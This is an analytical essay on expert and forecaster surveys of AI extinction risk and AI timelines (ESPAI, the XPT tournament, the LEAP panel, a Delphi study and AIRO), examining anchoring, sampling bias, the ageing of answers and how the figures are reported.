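In a follow-up, the organizers showed participants from the same group ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance of a fair coin landing tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of a person dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a random newborn becoming US president. Participants then estimated each risk as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The earlier estimate for AI was 2 percent, or 1 in 50, so it fell by a factor of 600,000.

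One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever number comes to mind first. Most everyday percentages lie between 1 and 99, so 2 percent can feel like a way to say "extremely unlikely". Examples such as lightning and the presidency may pull answers down just as artificially. The organizers changed the format and added examples at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated in this experiment. A follow-up could show some people the same rare events in percentages and ask others for odds after showing them only common events.

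Grace thinks the experiment does little to undermine ESPAI. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and among members of the public. If researchers who answered 5 percent really meant a tiny number, it would be unclear what the many who answered 10 or 50 percent meant. She would also expect people to lower their estimates after thinking about the subject for longer and considering other rare events, but the researchers who have thought about it most give similar or somewhat higher figures. Even if the effect is real, the lower answers may not be more reliable.

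Her last point is a good one, because an answer of 1 in 30 million makes extinction from AI this century 100 times less likely than a given person's death by lightning, and few people who had just answered 2 percent could have believed that. The argument about longer thought is weaker. People who have discussed AI risk for years have mostly heard it discussed in percentages, and those who find the idea absurd may have stopped thinking about it early on. The tournament's background material on AI also gave its experts an anchor by listing seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent.

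Neither number seems to reflect a settled belief among members of the public. Researchers probably have firmer views, but many had hardly considered extinction before taking ESPAI, and their 5 percent estimate may change nearly as easily with the wording of the question. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random, so it could test this by asking a few hundred respondents for odds instead of a percentage.

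### Whether the numbers carry information

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such figures, however carefully organizers collect them, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better reason. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a well-tested theory. Scientists can combine the two for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how often large ones should occur. Extinction from AI has no comparable history and no such theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts' guesses about it are no more credible than anyone else's, and that the explanations XPT participants wrote were ordinary speculation with numbers attached.

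Tim Harford, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, raised a similar doubt in September 2026. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned about AI, as saying that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford added that even an accurate number can leave out what matters. He described a mainframe manufacturer whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking whether customers would still want mainframes. A probability of doom likewise doesn't show what would go wrong or how to prevent it.

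The tournament supports much of this criticism. If participants had strong evidence, months of debate should have changed the minds of at least some of them. But the claim that experts have no special knowledge is too broad, since they gave more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters to what AI went on to achieve. They were better at judging how fast AI would improve, which is only part of judging whether it will kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who insisted on using the figures to prefer the superforecasters', but the accuracy results a year later did not support that advice.

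Grace's reply is that every policy rests on somebody's guess anyway, and a little arithmetic shows how far this is true. Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a disaster whose cost is L. It is worth paying for if the probability p of the disaster is high enough:

p > C / (f × L)

If a disaster would cost $100 trillion and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk, spending $10 billion on the precaution is worthwhile when the probability of the disaster is above 0.1 percent. Both groups' median estimates are above that threshold. If the precaution costs $100 billion, the threshold rises to 1 percent, which the experts' median exceeds but the superforecasters' does not. At $1 trillion, the threshold is 10 percent, and neither median exceeds it.

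Grace is right that a minister who turns down the $10 billion precaution is acting as if the risk were below 0.1 percent. But that decision commits the minister only to an upper limit on the risk, and the disagreement between experts and superforecasters does not affect whether to take the cheap precaution. Despite their different estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the tournament's organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks. The exact figure matters most for expensive measures, where the threshold for acting falls between the two groups' estimates, and the tournament does not show which group to follow in those cases. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as a reason for urgent analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

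The example also depends on the value of L. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who treats extinction as a nearly infinite loss can justify almost any measure with almost any probability. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Yet they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about the same unprecedented event. In a reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus asks how large that increase would be.

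The same reply argues that estimates are useful because they change. Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and about 70 percent on February 11, two weeks before the invasion. Karger makes a similar case in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, comparing forecasts of catastrophe to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have followed for decades. The comparison is only partly convincing, because economists find out every month what inflation was. A rising estimate of extinction risk shows that forecasters have become more worried, but nobody can check whether they tend to overreact, because there are no past human extinctions to compare their forecasts with.

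A forecasting record on other rare events might help, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. They calculate that if the two forecast different events of all kinds, it would take around 100 million forecasts to tell from the scores who was better. So many are needed because luck on everyday questions affects the scores much more than the small difference on rare ones. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough on the same assumptions.

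A contest limited to rare events could be much shorter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters whose true chance is one in a million. If the forecaster were right, there would be only about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that none of them happened. A few hundred disasters that failed to occur would therefore be enough to reveal a gross overestimate, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such errors are impossible to detect. But it is hard to find disasters similar enough to extinction from AI for the results to show how well someone forecasts that risk.

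Harford describes Tetlock's latest project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of the largest disaster by 2050 at under 5 percent. The smaller disasters are common enough for forecasts of them to be scored, and Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger ones from them. But people can usually stop a small disaster before it spreads, and the dispute in the tournament was largely about whether they could stop a big one.

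## The 2024 survey, published in 2026

AI Impacts ran ESPAI for the fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Portfolio is the only source for the month of publication, because AI Impacts' own announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is undated. The answers were therefore about 21 months old when they were published. Researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey, and their median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment doubled from 5 to 10 percent. The 2042 forecast may well have been out of date by publication, and the doubled median overstates the change in opinion.

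### A long wait

AI Impacts took far longer to publish its 2024 results than it had in 2022, when it took a day, or in 2023, when it took about two months. In July 2025 AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked a discussion forum for anything newer than the 2023 survey, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. In October 2025 she wrote on the AI Impacts blog that they were "coming soon". By then traders were betting on one of the answers in a Manifold prediction market, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024). In March 2026 the market's creator had to extend its deadline because the results needed to settle the bets were still not out.

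Meanwhile, people who wanted to know what researchers thought had to use the 2023 answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* relied on them in March 2026, and a month later Sarma and colleagues gave 2047 as the date for HLMI, using answers that were 30 months old. Neither could have used the newer answers, because only AI Impacts had them. The organizers could have prevented most of this reliance on old data by releasing the main figures at once and the full analysis later, as they did in 2022.

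### The sample

The organizers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. They received 2,052 responses, or 10 percent, and removed nearly a quarter of them because they came from people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. If the same share of the whole list was invited by mistake, the response rate among the intended recipients was still about 10 percent. Anyone comparing the rounds would want to know whether AI Impacts screened the 2023 responses in the same way.

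AI Impacts describes the 2024 survey as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 survey and the one by O'Donovan and colleagues were both larger. The description fits the 2023 survey and may be left over from it.

### A median that doubled

The table sets the 2024 results that Portfolio reports beside those of the previous round.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent chance of HLMI | 2047 | 2042 |
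| 50 percent chance of FAOL | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Extinction or disempowerment, mean | 16.2 percent | 18.3 percent |
| Gave 10 percent or more, all three versions of the question | 47 percent | 51 percent |
| Most optimistic if AI progress were faster | 39 percent | 34 percent |
| Most optimistic if AI progress were slower | 35 percent | 34 percent |

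The 47 percent combines the results that Grace and colleagues give for the three versions, weighted by the number of people who answered each.

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about an eighth, because people answer such questions in round numbers. Hardly anyone writes 7 percent, so the median is usually either 5 or 10. Hanania reports round quartiles for the December 2024 answers of 1, 10 and 25 percent.

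If 100 researchers answered as the 2023 sample did, 53 would give less than 10 percent, 47 would give 10 percent or more, and the median would be 5 percent. If four of them then changed their answer from 5 to 10 percent, 49 would be below 10 percent and 51 at or above it. The median would double to 10 percent, while the mean would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

In the 2023 results, for example, the median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice that of the general one, although the share of respondents who answered at least 10 percent was only four points higher. A median can also stay the same while opinions change. One trader on Manifold, apparently a bot, pointed out that the mean for an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023 while the median stayed at 5 percent.

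The real mean rose by 2.1 points, ten times as much as in the example, so more must have changed than four answers in 100. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole shift, since the difference between 47 and 51 percent would have a margin of error of about 3 points if both samples were random. But a change in who replied could easily explain it. Suppose that 46.5 percent of the field gave the risk at least 10 percent in both years, and that everyone was equally likely to answer in 2023. The 2024 figure would still reach 51 percent if 11.3 percent of these more worried researchers replied and 9.5 percent of the rest did. The overall response rate had just dropped by a third, so a gap of that size is quite possible.

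The new median is also more sensitive than the old one to who responds. By the formula used for the 2023 survey, the field's true median would be below 10 percent if worried researchers were just 4 percent more likely to answer than everyone else.

Other answers don't suggest that researchers had become twice as alarmed. The share who would be most optimistic if progress slowed down barely changed, although the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 percent. The share concerned about AI spreading false information fell from 86 to 83 percent. Researchers as a group had probably become a little more worried about extinction than a year before, and a small minority much keener on slowing AI progress.

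### How far the answers had aged

The HLMI date moved five years in the fourteen months between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. At that rate, it would have moved another seven and a half years in the 21 months before publication:

5 × 21 / 14 = 7.5

The date would then have been 2034 or 2035 by September 2026, about eight years away instead of 16.

This shows how much late swing could matter, but it is not a forecast, even of opinion. The answer depends almost entirely on which earlier period supplies the rate:

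| Period that supplies the rate | Change in the HLMI date | Further change in 21 months | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 1 year in 6 years | 0.3 years | 2042 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years in 14 months | 19.5 years | 2022 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 5 years in 14 months | 7.5 years | 2034 or 2035 |
| 2016 to 2024 | 19 years in 8 years | 4 years | 2038 |

In the second row, the date for an even chance of HLMI falls two years before anyone answered the survey, so the forecast date can't always move at a steady rate. It might be more sensible to assume that the remaining wait shrinks by a constant fraction over equal periods. Between the last two surveys, the wait for HLMI fell by a quarter, from 24 years to 18, and the wait for FAOL fell by a fifth, from 93 years to 74. If the HLMI wait kept shrinking at the same rate for another 21 months, it would be just under 12 years, which would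 put the date at about 2038.

If researchers had known in December 2024 that they would give a much earlier date by 2026, they would have had good reason to give it then. Careful forecasts change because of things the forecaster did not expect, and nobody can extrapolate those. The date has moved earlier in each of the last three rounds, which may mean that researchers keep underestimating progress. But one of those moves was a single year, so the evidence for this is weak.

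Enough happened after the survey to change respondents' minds. They answered seven months before AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and well before the resignations and public warnings of September 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the large gap between that result and the 34 percent in ESPAI may not reflect a change in opinion. ESPAI asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic, not whether development should slow down or stop.

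The age of the answers matters more for some uses than for others. The dates for HLMI and FAOL are still 56 years apart, so an error of seven years from ageing is small by comparison, and someone planning for mid-century can almost ignore it. But answers from December 2024 are close to useless for judging whether researchers have grown more alarmed this year.

### The researchers who don't publish

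ESPAI probably misses many frontier-company staff because their employers now publish less. A researcher who spent 2023 working on a secret model and published nothing got no invitation, so higher payments and more reminders would not have helped. Weighting can't fully repair the gap either, because the company researchers on the list are those who still publish, and they may work on different things from their colleagues who don't.

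This is acceptable in a survey of published authors, but a reader would be wrong to take the result as the opinion of the people building the strongest systems.

Researchers at frontier AI companies may well see things differently from academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, at universities and at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more skeptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively. Because the interviewees were few and not randomly chosen, the interviews can suggest the direction of a difference but not its size. If the difference holds more widely, ESPAI's dates are somewhat later than they would be if company staff were fully represented. In the 2023 survey, industry and academic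 respondents gave the same median probability of extinction, but "industry" covered far more than the few frontier companies.

Adding the missing people in proportion to their numbers might not change the results much. Suppose frontier staff should make up a tenth of the sample, none of them answered, and they would put the risk of extinction at 30 percent on average. Including them would raise the mean from 18.3 to 19.5 percent. If 80 percent of them put the risk at 10 percent or more, the share of the whole sample doing so would rise from 51 to 54 percent, and the median would almost certainly stay at 10 percent.

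The better reason to ask AI company employees is that they have seen systems nobody else has. A regulator deciding about an unreleased model may care more about the views of 50 people who have worked with it than about those of 1,500 who haven't. But those 50 also have jobs, and often shares, that depend on the outcome, so their answers should be reported separately, alongside the survey's average.

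### Asking three times

The other large study in the news that autumn, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), was instead a Delphi study, in which the same people answer anonymously several times and see one another's answers in between. The researchers recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. In September 2025 each expert rated up to 24 kinds of risk, keeping to those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would take extra precautions and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

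In October the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written reasons, without names, and could revise their own ratings. They did this again in November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

Letting respondents read one another's reasons anonymously helps most when they disagree because they have understood a question differently. ESPAI could use this method to examine the gap between its forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Respondents might notice that they had been thinking about adoption instead of feasibility, and correct themselves. Anonymity also stops a famous name from swaying the group.

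An expert who sees on a chart that most people gave 10 percent may move toward 10 percent without learning anything. Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier ratings in advance to save effort, which also makes it easy to leave them unchanged. Ratings that hold steady over three rounds may therefore reflect either conviction or fatigue. When a rating does change, we can't tell whether the cause was the other experts' reasons or news that arrived between rounds.

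The three rounds added only about two months to the delay. The study was published in June 2026, seven months after the last round, so its answers were seven to nine months old when they appeared. ESPAI's answers were 21 months old, even though it questioned people only once, so a survey of researchers need not take that long to publish.

The Delphi panel is weaker on who took part. Saeri and colleagues could trace 826 invitations, from which 163 people, or 20 percent, completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks, and nobody can calculate a response rate for them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that having experts rate only their own specialty may push the figures up further. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

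### Eighteen risks become one

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no extra precautions are taken. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. With pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent. These are averages, so a few very high answers may have raised them.

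In September 2026, NDTV merged these 18 figures into a single 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, which the experts never gave. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest one, so on the panel's averages it is at least 21.5 percent, more than twice NDTV's figure. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 percent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. They are surely not independent, since one disaster could count under several headings, and Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess the combined probability. The combined chance implied by the panel's averages could therefore be anywhere from 21.5 percent to above 85 percent.

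NDTV's number is too low for what it describes, but readers could also think it refers to something much worse than the experts meant. In this study, losses above $100 billion count as a catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also includes harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial, because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe in this sense without expecting anyone to die. Forecasters in the XPT, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, put the chance of one by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent.

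Portfolio handled the ESPAI results more carefully in October. It gave the month of the fieldwork, both the mean and the median, and a warning that the results were opinions about something unprecedented. It also said the data were more than 18 months old, "not that this would diminish their significance". That is fair for Portfolio's argument that researchers had been worried long before that autumn's headlines, because answers from 2024 support it better than new ones would. But those answers are much weaker evidence of what researchers thought in October 2026.

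Portfolio also stressed that the expected wait for HLMI had shrunk by 27 years since 2016, but eight of those years are simply the time that passed between 2016 and 2024.

Old figures stay in use after new ones appear. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported how 241 language models from 33 developers answered ESPAI's extinction question. The models' median answer was 10 percent, which the paper compared with the researchers' median of 5 percent from October 2023. The researchers' median in December 2024 was also 10 percent, but this match would not be independent confirmation, because language models learn from text in which people have quoted these surveys for years.

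## A monthly expert panel in 2025 and 2026

LEAP could in principle solve two of ESPAI's problems, the long delay before publication and the lack of data on how individuals change their minds. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT, has surveyed the same experts for LEAP roughly every month, and it plans to continue for at least three years. Results now come out a few weeks after fieldwork. But LEAP repeats a given question only about once a year, and in 2026 events made some answers out of date before the institute had published them.

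### The 339 experts

The organizers wanted people whom policymakers were likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* lists four groups: heavily cited computer scientists and authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. The organizers also added people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey. They included 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answer the surveys for comparison.

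An expert earns about $167 per survey and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, nearly three times as long as ESPAI's respondents in 2023. Despite the pay, only 280 of the 4,013 people on the full invitation list (7 percent) completed a survey. The other 59 panelists presumably joined in other ways, such as through recommendations.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14 percent of the experts invited and 28 percent of those who answered. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18 percent of those invited but only 8 percent of those who answered. The organizers weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the main results hardly changed. As with ESPAI, weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences of opinion.

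The industry experts' forecasts rarely differed significantly from those of the other three groups. This is mildly reassuring given how few company staff ESPAI included, but only 20 of LEAP's industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so few that only a large difference would be detectable. Several panelists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so the best-informed answers to those questions may be missing.

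### Monthly surveys, yearly repeats

Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions, most with detailed rules for deciding the outcome. The rules make it possible to score the forecasts later and make people less likely to interpret a question differently. They don't always prevent confusion, and the organizers dropped one early question, on the use of AI in school lessons, because so many people had misunderstood it.

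The panel forecasts a different topic each month, such as robotics, security or the economy. The organizers intend to repeat their recurring questions once a year, so the latest answer to a minister's question may be nearly a year old. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s.

Asking every question every month would exhaust the panelists, but the panel could ask a different third of them one short question about risk each month, so that each person answered it four times a year. With 113 people answering each month, the margin of error on a percentage would be about 9 points, small enough to detect a sudden change of opinion but not a gradual one.

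### The same people, nine months later

The institute repeated a question for the first time in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The question uses the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (of the century), agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists divide 100 percent probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040. Each panelist's expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities, so 50 percent each on levels 7 and 9 gives an expected level of 8.

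Wave 8 included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered Wave 1 in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' mean expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individuals changed their answers much more. Across both groups, 15 percent raised their expected level by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point.

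That is about 40 people going up and 29 going down, and most of these moves cancel out in the average. If each of the 69 had moved by 1.5 points, together they would have raised the mean by only 1.5 × (0.15 − 0.11), or 0.06 points. Most of the rise would then have come from small upward moves by the other 74 percent. A slight shift across the whole group therefore looks more likely than a complete change of mind by a minority, unless the people who went up moved much further than those who went down.

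Some of the large moves are probably noise, since few people could reproduce their own probabilities after nine months. If all 69 had moved at random, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 29 nearly a quarter of the time. The mean is better evidence of a real change because it uses everybody's answers, and a panel measures a change in the mean more precisely than two separate samples do. With n people in each wave, the variance of the measured change is

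- separate samples: 2σ² / n
- same people twice: 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

Here σ is the spread of opinion among experts and ρ is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. Suppose σ is 1 and ρ is 0.6, which would leave roughly three-quarters of people within a point of their first answer, as in LEAP. With 200 experts, the panel's margin of error on the change would be about 0.12 points, so a rise of 0.20 would be clear. With two separate samples of 200, the margin would be 0.20, so the same rise would be borderline. Each sample would need 2.5 times as many people to match the panel's margin.

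The institute also reports which level each person considered most likely, and the change looks larger on that measure. The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent. But a person's most likely level can change after a tiny shift in probabilities, for example from 36 percent on level 7 and 34 percent on level 8 to 34 percent on level 7 and 36 percent on level 8.

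A more recent survey can give later dates. Wave 8 asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and an even chance some years later. ESPAI's respondents, who answered 16 months earlier, gave an even chance by 2042 for HLMI, which includes physical tasks. The choice of respondents and the form of the question evidently matter more here than the age of the answers.

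### Dropout and practice

The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23 percent between Waves 1 and 2, and by 4 percent between Waves 2 and 3. NIMLAS (2026), a University of Michigan project on long-running surveys, distinguishes participants whom researchers cannot find from those who can be found but don't respond. Nonresponse is the more likely problem in a panel of well-known professionals, and NIMLAS suggests fatigue, fading interest and busyness as reasons for it. Busyness may not be random, because company staff are probably busiest around a major release or a safety scare, when their opinions are also most likely to change.

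At most 399 experts and superforecasters answered Wave 1, so the 264 who answered again are at least 66% of them. If a third of the experts dropped out, they would have had to lower their expected level by about 0.4 on average to cancel the rise among those who stayed. That decrease would be as large as the superforecasters' increase, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the result, though it could have made the experts' rise look bigger or smaller than it was.

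Taking part may also change the people who stay, an effect that survey researchers call panel conditioning. By Wave 8, an expert who had answered every survey at the usual pace had spent about six hours forecasting AI. The institute supplies background figures with its questions, and panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's. This may well make them better forecasters, but it also makes them less typical of the experts they represent. The white paper acknowledges that sharing background information makes forecasts less independent. To measure the effect of conditioning, the institute could ask new recruits and existing panelists the same repeated question at the same time. If the two groups gave similar answers, conditioning would have done little harm.

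### Overtaken by events

Wave 8 also asked about a test by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the longest software tasks, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate. When the wave opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had already risen by 84 percent of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

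The published median therefore includes some people who had seen the result, but probably more who hadn't. The Forecasting Research Institute could estimate how far one piece of news moves expert opinion by comparing answers from before and after May 8, although early and late respondents may differ in other ways. It published the wave on June 2, three weeks after the survey closed. That is fast for a survey, but METR's result had already made the forecast look too low.

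Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10 and asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2028 and 50 percent by 2030. Some panelists thought governments would act soon because Anthropic had judged Mythos dangerous enough to hold back. Others thought such voluntary restraint made government action less necessary.

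On June 12, two days after the wave closed, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the directive did not count because both models had already been released. The ruling follows the question's wording, so the directive doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. But a company deciding whether to build a product on those models would have cared about losing access whether the order came before or after release. Precise rules make a forecast easier to score but can exclude events that matter to the person using it.

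### The chance of a catastrophe

Wave 9 is also the source of LEAP's main figures on catastrophic risk. The question defined a catastrophe much as the XPT had, as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists forecast it with and without an assumption about the speed of AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
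|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Rapid progress | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| None | 0.3 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |

The institute's summary says that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio is more than 12 for 2030, the date that matters most for a decision now. Experts who disagree about these figures may therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI is advancing, and new evidence on that arrives every few months.

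The panel thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70 percent and the public's was 35 percent. The experts' median for the larger disaster by 2050 was 2 percent, so a headline about "the risk from AI" could use either 2 or 62 percent.

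Wave 10 ran from June 16 to July 7 and covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction, but none of catastrophe. On September 11 the institute was still using Wave 9 as its human benchmark for catastrophic risk, so it had probably not repeated the question by then. If it asks the question yearly, the next answers will come in about May 2027. Nobody can therefore use LEAP to tell whether the events of September 2026 made experts more worried about catastrophe.

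### A Millennium Prize problem

Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent. Bazir's short summary of the results gives a median of 20 percent for 2030.

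The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 settled one of the seven, 14 months after the wave closed. If spread evenly over the intervening years, the experts' 20 percent forecast for 2030 implies about a 5 percent chance of success by that month.

LEAP scores such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The median forecast for 2040 scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and the median for 2030 scores 0.64. An expert who gave 81 percent for 2040 scores 0.04, and one who gave 30 percent scores 0.49.

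LEAP's experts were closer than ESPAI's respondents in 2023, who expected such a feat to take 27 years, though part of the difference may be that LEAP also counts substantial help from AI. The experts' forecasts for METR's test and for the Millennium problem were both too cautious. That isn't enough to conclude that the panel underestimates AI in general, especially since, as in the XPT, such questions resolve early only when AI succeeds. But the two results are a reason to doubt that recent answers from well-paid experts will be accurate.

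### Three scenarios and a vote

The most disputed question in LEAP comes from its first wave. It describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and respondents forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists will then choose each one as the best match for what has happened. On average, experts expected 28 percent to choose slow progress and 23 percent to choose rapid progress.

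*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objects first to the scenarios respondents can choose from. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Respondents cannot choose a future in which AI hardly improves. The critic argues that calling this much progress "slow" may anchor people's expectations too high.

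One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that a question with more scenarios would take longer to answer. Other questions, such as the one with Silver's scale, cover the full range. Some people had complained that the slow scenario had already come true.

The critic's complaint that the slow scenario is too ambitious now looks weak for software. By May 2026, a model could do three-hour tasks with 80 percent success, and doing half of all eight-hour jobs is not obviously harder. The separate complaint about anchoring stands until someone tests it. The institute could do so by giving half the panel a scenario with almost no progress and comparing the answers. The report's author said that LEAP was running experiments on framing, though not necessarily this one.

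The second objection concerns how the institute reported the answers. It first said that experts gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance, but they had predicted a share of votes. Suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has probability p, that a share a of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that a share b will choose it if it doesn't. The share the panelist should expect is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

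This equals p only if everybody recognizes rapid progress when it happens and nobody sees it when it doesn't, so that a is 100 percent and b is zero. Otherwise, panelists with very different beliefs can give the same answer. A panelist who is certain that rapid progress won't happen, but expects 23 percent of colleagues to think it has, answers 23 percent. Another panelist who gives it a 46 percent chance, and expects only half the panel to recognize it, also answers 23 percent.

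The report's author at first defended the word "probability", arguing that a group's later judgment can stand in for the truth when no official result exists. That is a reasonable way to score the question, but a predicted share of votes is not the probability that the scenario will happen. After further criticism, including from the blogger titotal, the institute changed the text to say that experts expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction came within about three weeks, but anyone who had already quoted the first version might have missed it.

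After Wave 5 in February 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) made a similar complaint, that a blog summary had dropped the full report's qualifications about when AI would overtake superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But monthly publication does carry a real risk that most readers will see only the summary.

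### Forecasts without panelists

On September 11, 2026, the institute launched a faster instrument than LEAP, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). This is the project Harford described, in which AI models forecast catastrophes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), AIRO runs every week. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard shows the median forecast of four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

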